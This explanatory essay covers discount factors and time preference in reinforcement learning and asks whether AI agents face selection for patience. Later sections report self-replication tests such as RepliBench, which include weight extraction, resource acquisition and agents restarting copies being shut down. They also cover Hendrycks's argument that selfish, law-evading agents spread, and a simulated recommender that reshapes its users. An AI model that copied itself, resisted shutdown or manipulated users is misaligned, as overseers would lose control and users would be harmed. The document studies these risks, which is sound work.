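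Agent57 was the first deep-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The horizon matters in *Skiing* because a player racing downhill through a series of gates receives a reward only at the end, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. If the finish is 1,000 steps away, the penalty for missing a gate is discounted to 0.004 percent of its full weight when γ is 0.99, but only to 90 percent when γ is 0.9999. Agent57 soon settled on a high γ for this game, though it needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human score.

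A high γ was not best for every game. An earlier agent, R2D2, also beat the human benchmark on *Skiing* with γ fixed at 0.9999, but became unstable when it used that value on all the games. On *Hero*, Agent57 generally selected a lower γ and gave more weight to its curiosity reward. On several other games, it started with low values of γ and moved to higher ones as it improved.

Agent57 varies curiosity along with γ, so its success doesn't show how much γ contributed. In a cleaner comparison, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave a version of R2D2 a bandit that chose only γ. The agent then beat the human benchmark on 54 games, up from 52. On ten especially difficult games, its average score rose by nearly 20 percentage points, with scores capped at the human level. A bandit with an undiscounted objective therefore chose different amounts of discounting for different games.

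### Copying the better learners

Population-based training is closer to natural selection than meta-gradients and bandits, which adjust settings without any reproduction. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train 10 to 80 agents at once on reinforcement learning tasks. Each agent learns from its own experience, and the program periodically ranks them by recent score. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth receives the neural network and settings of a randomly chosen agent in the top fifth. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and learning continues.

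Compared with choosing settings at random and keeping them fixed, this method raised average performance from 93 to 106 percent of human level on a set of three-dimensional tasks, from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 percent on small *StarCraft II* tasks. The populations varied the learning rate and, on some tasks, how much the agents explored, the weight they gave to internal rewards, and how many steps of experience they used for each update. They did not vary the discount factor γ, so the gains are not evidence about time preference.

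Varying γ in this way would also take some care, because multiplying 0.99 by 1.2 gives 1.188, and a γ above one would make distant rewards count more than near ones. It makes more sense to vary the horizon. Multiplying a horizon of 100 steps by 0.8 or 1.2 gives 80 or 120 steps, which correspond to a γ of 0.9875 or about 0.9917.

Later population experiments differ on whether they vary γ. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) varied it while training teams to play simulated soccer, and *SINDy-RL* (2024) varied it among six values in a population of 20 simulated swimmers. *Sample Factory* (2020), which trained agents on a shooting game, varied the learning rate and several reward settings but not γ. *Benchmarking Population-Based Reinforcement Learning across Robotic Tasks with GPU-Accelerated Simulation* (2024) also kept γ fixed.

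| Experiment | Could γ vary? | Values of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | No | Fixed |
| *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* | Yes | Rose during training |
| *Sample Factory* | No | Fixed |
| *SINDy-RL* | Yes | 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 or 1 |
| *Benchmarking Population-Based Reinforcement Learning across Robotic Tasks with GPU-Accelerated Simulation* | No | 0.99 |

The soccer experiment is the clearest case of selection acting on γ in a population. As the players progressed from random movement to chasing the ball and then to coordinated play, the population's discount factor rose, so the players gave more weight to distant rewards. This fits the idea that longer horizons become more useful as players gain skill. The experimenters also let a separate γ evolve for each type of reward, such as those for scoring and for conceding a goal, because they suspected that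 different rewards might need different horizons.

However, γ can rise even if patience didn't help. The program copies an agent's whole network along with its settings, so a value of γ can spread because the agent that has it plays well for other reasons. Biologists call the same effect in genes hitchhiking. It is strongest in small populations that reproduce asexually, and a few dozen learners that copy one another resemble such a population. Researchers could test for it by giving identical copies of a good player different values of γ and seeing which did better.

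### Robots that inherit how they learn

In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya combined learning and evolution in small wheeled robots. The robots had to find batteries to recharge, and they "mated" by exchanging software over an infrared link. Since there were only a few robots, each hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it.

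Each agent learned basic survival behaviours by reinforcement learning during its lifetime. Over generations, evolution changed how agents chose between those behaviours, what they found rewarding, and their metaparameters, settings that usually include the learning rate and the discount factor γ. The agents did not exchange fitness scores, unlike in population-based training, where a program ranks the learners by score.

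The Japanese research institute OIST described a more direct experiment on discounting in a 2012 report. In a simulation, some learners used the same γ everywhere, while others used a γ that depended on their situation. The experimenters evolved the pattern of γ values for 50 generations. An inherited pattern that varies γ by situation resembles Robson and Robalino's flexible discount rate, which adjusts to conditions.

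*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) replaces the ranking of learners with simulated births and deaths. Its agents inherit, with mutations, the rewards they get from eating and moving, and they learn from those rewards during their lives. This is closer to the biological models, which don't score the animals. But the rewards are what evolve, so the paper is more relevant to what agents come to want than to how long they will wait for it.

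### Learners that should not care about the future

An outer process that can select γ can also make learners more patient when γ is fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with learners whose γ was fixed at zero, so their own objective gave no weight to later rewards. Under population-based training, many of them still came to give up immediate reward for later reward.

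The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. At each step, it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, whatever it did on the previous step. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. A learner that discounted correctly would cooperate if γ were above 0.5 and defect if it were lower, including at zero.

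Each agent's behaviour depended on a single number that set its chance of defecting. When the agents learned alone, they almost always ended up defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, with groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. At regular intervals, the program ranked the learners only by their reward on the interval's last step, replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and varied the learning rate. In large groups with short intervals, the learners often cooperated more than they defected.

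A learner that has been cooperating is likely to have a better last reward than one that has been defecting, so the outer process tends to copy the number that makes a learner cooperate. The learner's own updates push it back towards defection, but if copying happens often enough, its effect outweighs that of the updates. This is more likely in larger groups because they contain more unusually cooperative learners to copy.

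Cooperation can persist even when the program compares learners after every step, which leaves no time for a sacrifice to pay off before the comparison. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating learners, each of which gets 0. If one starts to defect, it gets 0.5 and the program copies it over another learner. On the next step, the original defector gets −0.5 because it defected last time, while the new one gets 0.5 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. On the step after that, by the rewards in the table, both defectors get −0.5 and the three cooperators still get 0, so the program begins to copy cooperators over defectors.

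One of two control experiments to separate the possible causes used a different outer process, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over an interval. The agents became cooperative only when the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect if the outer process was selecting for later reward. The result also shows that the effect doesn't require a population.

The other control had no outer process. A simple learner with γ at zero kept an average reward for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. Since it tended to repeat itself, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. It could therefore credit its current choice with the benefit of its previous one. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters started it with a false record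 of having defected and been penalised. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

Another test had no rewards or discount factor. The program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero on the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduced the error on the next. Programs that learned alone did not do this, but those in large groups under population-based training often did.

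### A recommender that changes its audience

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. To show why it might matter, they simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The program had to predict which article a user would click on. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The program could therefore become more accurate either by predicting better or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

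One experiment, repeated 20 times, compared 20 learners with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, the training ranked the learners by accuracy and replaced the worse ones with copies of the better ones, without varying any settings. Selection made the learners more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, the selected learners had changed their audiences more than the unselected ones if accuracy was above 60 percent, and less if it was below.

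The simulation is very crude, and its audience would have changed under any recommender. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually remained. The comparison shows only that selection can strengthen such a change, not how large the effect would be in a real news service.

### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, in a fixed rotation. If a learner sacrifices reward to cooperate, the extra reward that results goes to a competitor, the next learner to enter that copy, so cooperating gives the first learner no advantage in the outer process's selection.

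In biological terms, swapping separates the saver from its heirs, as if every newborn in Sozou's model left for a random patch.

Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners that trained alone. The main exception was a group of ten learners that the program compared after every step. They still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also caused the simple learner with the misleading averages to defect in every run.

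Swapping did not work for the news service. Each simulated audience developed differently, so what a learner had learned from one was of little use with the next. Swapping mostly made learning harder when there was no selection, and it made little difference to the audience when there was selection. A real recommender would probably have the same difficulty, because readers differ from country to country.

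### Learning rules found by machines

Some systems built after these experiments let a machine design much more of the learner. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020), a second neural network computes the target that the agent learns from. It receives each reward, the discount factor γ and the estimated value of the next state, working backwards from the latest step. Because γ is only one input to a rule that the network can change, the agent's effective discounting may follow no simple formula.

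In 2025, a Google DeepMind team published a learning rule called DiscoRL in *Nature*. A similar process had discovered the rule from the experience of many agents in many environments, and it outperformed the leading hand-designed rules on the 57 Atari games. The outer process still aimed to maximize the usual discounted sum of rewards, so people still had to choose a discount factor, but for the outer process instead of the learning rule itself.

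### Discounting in language models

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and in reinforcement learning it often gets a single reward when the answer is complete. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for only 0.004 percent of the reward for a correct answer. Raising γ to 0.997 would increase that to 5 percent.

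Developers of language models commonly don't discount rewards within an answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model described in 2025, learned by writing several answers to each question. Its training method compared each answer's reward with the group average and gave every token in an answer the same credit. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an openly published training recipe from the same year, explicitly sets the discount factor, γ, to one.

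When γ is one, training counts the tokens of an answer equally, but nothing that happens after the answer ends affects the reward. The end of the episode is therefore a sharp horizon, and a γ of one does not make the model infinitely patient. It describes only how the training method treats delays before that point, so we can't infer from it how the model would choose between a benefit this year and one next year.

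Discounting becomes useful again when a model works in several rounds. Kevin, a model that Cognition trained in 2025 to write code for graphics processors, could test its code and improve it. Each attempt received credit for its own score, plus 0.4 times the score of the next attempt, 0.16 times the one after, and so on. A failed attempt that led to a score of 2 in the next round received 0.8 in credit from that score. The developers reported choosing a discount factor (γ) of 0.4 because it worked better than the alternative they tried. This too is selection by results, but people did the selecting. The model did not inherit γ, which was a setting of the training method.

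### Where the comparison with biology holds

Population-based training meets the conditions for selection on patience, with copying taking the place of birth. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, it favoured learners that gave up present reward for later reward when the later reward went to the same line of learners. This effect mostly disappeared when swapping sent the later reward to a different line. The evolutionary models predict the same pattern for saving.

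The experiment also separates the two levels more clearly than any animal study could. Biologists infer an animal's discount rate from its choices, but these learners had a γ of zero written into their code. They still behaved as if γ were above 0.5, because the outer process acted directly on their behaviour. The value of γ in a training program is therefore not enough to predict how patient the trained system will be.

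The comparison fails because learners don't gain copies in proportion to their scores. In the evolutionary models, a type with twice as many surviving births leaves twice as many descendants, so we can calculate how many later births make up for one now. When the program replaces the bottom fifth of learners with copies of the top fifth, a learner that barely makes the top fifth can expect as many copies as one with ten times its score. How much later reward would make up for a loss now therefore depends on how close the competitors are, and the rate of copying doesn't determine a general discount rate.

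The program also keeps the population at a fixed size and decides when to compare its members. Suppose one learner would score 10, 11 and 12 at three successive comparisons, and another would score 5, 12 and 30. If a score of 5 is in the bottom fifth, the program overwrites the second learner before its scores improve. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy in this way. Their agents took between one and ten million steps between comparisons, so selection could favor sacrifices whose benefits came well beyond the 100-step horizon of a typical γ. However, an agent whose slow start left it near the bottom at the next comparison would still be overwritten.

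Finally, a discount rate in Rogers's model describes which trades an animal will accept, but γ in a learning program also affects how fast the program learns and how much errors in its estimates distort its choices. Selection can therefore lower γ because data is scarce and raise it as the learner improves, even if mortality, growth and relatedness stay the same. An evolved γ of 0.99 would reflect both the difficulty of the task and the value of waiting.

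## Whether AI agents are under selection for time preference

Population-based training selects among learners within one training run. After training, people copy, adopt and discard the systems, and an agent with access to computers might copy itself. These processes could favour a particular level of patience if AI agents meet the usual three conditions for selection: they differ in patience, pass it on, and leave more or fewer successors because of it.

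The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these three conditions. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems in general can easily meet them, because companies adapt the systems to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and use some much more than others. But a population can evolve in one trait and not in another, so each condition has to hold for patience in particular.

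### How patient language models appear to be

Researchers mostly measure the patience of language models the way they measure people's, by offering a choice between money now and more money later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model would choose as often as the immediate $1,000.

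The hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic formula fitted larger models' answers better, which Mazeika and colleagues take to mean that these models give considerable weight to the future. The shape of the curve alone does not show this, because a hyperbolic curve with an α of 1 per month leaves a reward five years away with less than 2 percent of its value. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

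*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The annual interest rates that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Varying the user's name among 36 options had no significant effect in the six models tested.

These rates may reflect financial knowledge more than patience. A user who can earn 4 percent in a savings account should take $100 now over $103 in a year, however patient she is. A model could give the same advice by comparing the offer with savings rates, without having any time preference of its own.

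Other studies disagree even on whether models are more or less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), an early GPT model's answers implied discount rates of roughly 170 to 220 percent a year, with higher rates in languages whose grammar marks the future more strongly. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people. But Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found rates three to eight times lower than people's on a standard questionnaire. At the human rate in their comparison, $100 in thirty days is worth about $72 now, compared with $87 at the upper limit for the models. The studies used different models, questions and formulas, so the results don't establish that models have become more patient.

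The answers are stable under some changes but not others. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the general preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured survived translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text. But the paper also argues that the setting in which a model works can reshape its preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made one small model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow ordinary discounting, in which a larger premium makes the later sum more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so.

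### Answers and conduct

A model that chooses the later sum in a questionnaire may not act patiently when it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would produce better work when offered outcomes they had ranked highly. They conclude that consistent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

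Choosing a larger, later reward can also be a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the investor needed the money within one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its answer depended on which option was listed first. Several leading commercial models chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases.

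*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested behavior over many steps by adapting the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. In each simulated minute, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat for one point or wait, and it received two points if it waited for all twenty minutes. An agent that cares only about points should wait if it discounts them at less than about 3.5 percent a minute.

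In 19,200 runs, 76 percent of agents waited to the end, and about half of the others ate at the first opportunity. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent assigned the role of a child as for one assigned the role of an adult. When the experimenters removed both the age and the attitude to sweets from the instructions, almost every agent waited. The same model produced all of these results, so much of the impatience came from the roles.

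The marshmallow test also involves an unusual kind of waiting, because time passes only in the text. Long practical tasks are closer to what agents usually do, but finishing one depends on skill and obedience as well as patience. An agent may work on a program for days because its instructions require it, or stop early because it can't solve the problem. A better test would let the agent choose between a quick, small success and a slow, large one, both within its ability.

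### What a copy inherits

A language model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. A model with an exact copy of those weights will answer the same question with the same probabilities, so it inherits any patience stored in them unchanged. But an agent also has instructions, a memory of earlier work, and a program that lets it use tools, all of which its operators can change without altering the weights.

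In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a study of self-replication, an agent based on an openly available model has to copy both the weights and the code to copy itself. An agent based on a company's private model copies only its program and settings, and the copy continues to use the model on the company's servers. A thousand lineages of this second kind could have different instructions and memories but identical weights. Selection among them could not change any patience that comes from the weights, but the company could change it in all of them at once by replacing the model.

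Selection could still act on instructions if they affect patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then had them choose between getting a few cents sooner or later. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini changed their choices almost as much as the test allowed. The other models changed much less, and some moved in the opposite direction to the instruction. A lineage of agents based on either of those two responsive models could inherit patience through a single sentence in its instructions, and lose it when a user rewrote that sentence.

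Inheritance between one model and its successor is harder to trace. Developers may reuse data, methods or weights, and Hendrycks counts all of these as inheritance, even when they train the new model from scratch. *EconEvals* gives some idea of how well implied interest rates carry over:

| Models, in order of release | Implied annual rates |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4 and 4.5 | 11.4%, 6.9%, 6.8% |
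| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 7.5%, 5.3% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, 2.5 and 3 (preview) | 7.4%, 5.4%, 11.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 6.7%, 4.1%, 4.9% |

Claude Sonnet's rate hardly changed between versions 4 and 4.5, but Gemini's doubled in one release. That change is nearly as large as the range across all 16 models. If these rates measure patience, new versions don't reliably inherit it from their predecessors.

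Some effects of earlier training may persist without showing in ordinary answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that reached similar preferences by different routes through post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. How well the final preferences held up when a prompt pushed against them depended largely on the preferences each model had acquired in the first stage. The experiment tested values, not patience, but it suggests that two models with the same measured discount rate could retain it to different degrees when developers train them further.

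### Who decides which systems spread

Three groups can decide how many copies of a system there will be.

| Who decides | What spreads | When patience would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weights, data and training methods | If patient models do better in the developer's tests |
| Users | More running copies of a model they choose | If users like the advice or work of patient models |
| Agents themselves | Weights and code, or only a program and its settings | If patient agents make more copies that last |

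Hendrycks's argument mainly concerns the first two groups now and the third in the future. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI systems and weaken safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He concludes that the most influential AI agents are likely to be selfish.

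For example, a company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Hendrycks argues that careful developers can't prevent this by making their own systems safe, because less careful developers will outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand.

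However, people choose which AI systems to copy, as breeders choose which animals to breed. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and many became gentler because people preferred gentle dogs. If developers and customers want AI systems that obey the law and plan ahead, competition between developers can favour those traits. Hendrycks replies that developers who compete for money or military power don't choose freely. His reply is strongest where buyers can't see the harm a system does or where the harm falls on others. It is weaker for patience, because a customer who wants a reliable product has a reason to pay for work that holds up later.

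Developers can also change a trait between one generation and the next, which breeders can't easily do. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to show that selection doesn't require genes, separates the two effects:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + average of (w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a system's discount rate, w is its number of successors, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much its successors' rate differs from its own. The covariance Cov(w, z) is negative if systems with lower discount rates have more successors. The first term gives the effect of selection, and the second gives the effect of changes during transmission.

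Suppose one system discounts at 4 percent and another at 8 percent, so the average is 6 percent. The patient one has three successors and the impatient one has one. If successors inherit their rates exactly, the average falls to 5 percent, and selection accounts for the whole change. But if the developers retrain all four successors to discount at 7 percent, the average rises to 7 percent. Selection still lowers the average by 1 point, but retraining raises it by 2 points.

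Developers already have some ways to make such changes. They choose the discount factor in reinforcement learning (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026, *Why wait?*). Rios-Sialer and colleagues more than tripled the relative odds that a small model would give a long-term answer by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. These methods can override selection on patience only if developers measure the trait and care about it. Otherwise, a change made for another reason could move the discount rate in either direction.

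The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. In the earlier example, a rare type with a growth advantage of 1 percent took 694 generations to become as common as its rival. At two generations of models a year, that would take 347 years. If the advantage instead doubled the type's numbers relative to its rival each generation, it would take about five years. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become extremely short once AI systems design their successors, which would leave people less time to correct an unwanted trend.

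He accepts that selection is not inevitable, because unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent competition. He also proposes working on agents' motivations, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. He and a defender of deliberate design therefore disagree mostly about how much freedom competition will leave designers.

### Agents that copy themselves

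Human choices would matter less if agents could spread on their own. Selection would then favour agents that discounted resources at about the rate at which they multiplied, as the earlier calculations for copies showed. For this selection to occur, agents would have to copy themselves repeatedly and pass on differences in patience.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the first of these requirements with *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues), which gave five models 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, extracting model weights, running copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The models worked in an isolated environment, often with simulated outside services. A model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but the Institute doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could. If replication took four independent steps and a model succeeded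 at each 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its later tests as simplified self-replication. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, success rates on the Institute's evaluations rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. The Institute still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. At that time, it had no evidence that models were trying to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the findings come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk.

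Later tests come closer to the complete process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) studies hacking and replication together, which earlier work had studied separately. It also distinguishes a system's propensity to replicate from its capability to succeed.

Other experiments put agents in situations where copying might be useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses two such situations. In one, an agent has to balance the workload on a computing service, which may require more copies. In the other, an automated process repeatedly shuts down services to save resources. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* includes a similar threat, in which an agent sees its copies disappearing. One measure of success is whether the agent starts a new copy.

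Selection on patience would require many lineages to copy themselves over several generations, and the more patient lineages to grow at a different rate from the rest. A single successful copy would not be enough. The experiments measure whether agents replicate, not which kinds leave more descendants.

### What rapid replacement rewards

The research on patience shows how quickly developers replace their leading models. In September 2025, Mazyaki and colleagues were testing GPT-4o. *EconEvals* included GPT-5, and by June 2026 Rios-Sialer and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4. *EconEvals* could not run one of its tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro because the model was no longer available.

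In the biological models, a high death rate makes animals impatient. A short period of use before retirement favours impatience in a language model only if impatient conduct leads people to make more copies of it or build more successors from it. A language model doesn't gain copies by choosing $100 now over $110 next year.

Whether AI agents are under selection for time preference depends on how long people wait before they judge a model. Suppose one coding assistant saves a customer ten hours in the first month, but its shortcuts require an hour of repairs in every later month. A more careful assistant saves six hours in the first month and causes no repairs.

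| When the customer compares them | Net hours saved by the quick assistant | Hours saved by the careful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 10 | 6 |
| After 5 months | 6 | 6 |
| After 12 months | −1 | 6 |

Customers will choose the quick assistant if they judge after a month and the careful one if they judge after a year. If new models arrive every six months and customers compare them in short trials, they may never see most of the repairs that the quick assistant's work needs. Developers who build on the better-selling model would then spread the habits that made those repairs necessary. Hendrycks similarly notes that merely appearing useful can help a system spread.

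Selection can also favour long horizons when models are replaced quickly. If customers want agents that can complete projects lasting several weeks, a model that neglects later steps will fail during the trial. Developers can also test for delayed costs before release, for example by asking a second agent to modify a program the first one wrote. The horizon that selection favours therefore depends on the tests and contracts as much as on the time until the next release.

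In either case, selection would act directly on behavior and only indirectly on time preference, as it did with Krueger and colleagues' learners. The quick assistant might be careless rather than impatient, and the careful one might be following better instructions.

### Patience and the number of copies

None of these studies shows that inherited differences in patience affect how often an AI agent is copied. Each measures patience or replication, but none compares patient and impatient versions of an agent to see which leaves more successors.

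Mazeika and colleagues come closest to testing this with a measure they call fitness alignment. They described outcomes in which an AI system replicates, and scored each by multiplying the benefit to reproduction by how similar the copies were to the system. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. The outcome scores correlated moderately with the models' preferences, and some models had alignment scores above 50 percent. But this preliminary test measured which outcomes models favoured, not how many copies they left, and it did not relate the scores to discount rates.

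The implied discount rates in *EconEvals* don't show whether AI agents are under selection for time preference. The rates fell over successive Claude models and rose in the latest Gemini model, but this covers only a few releases, and developers changed much else at the same time. Even if the rates fell steadily, we couldn't tell whether customers preferred patient models, developers trained for patience, or patience was a by-product of better financial reasoning.

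A direct test would use versions of one model that differ in patience but have the same skills. Researchers would give them to similar groups of users, record which versions the users kept, and check whether models trained from those versions inherited the difference in patience. A developer could do the first two steps with existing models. For the third, it would have to train successors by its normal methods, without correcting their patience.
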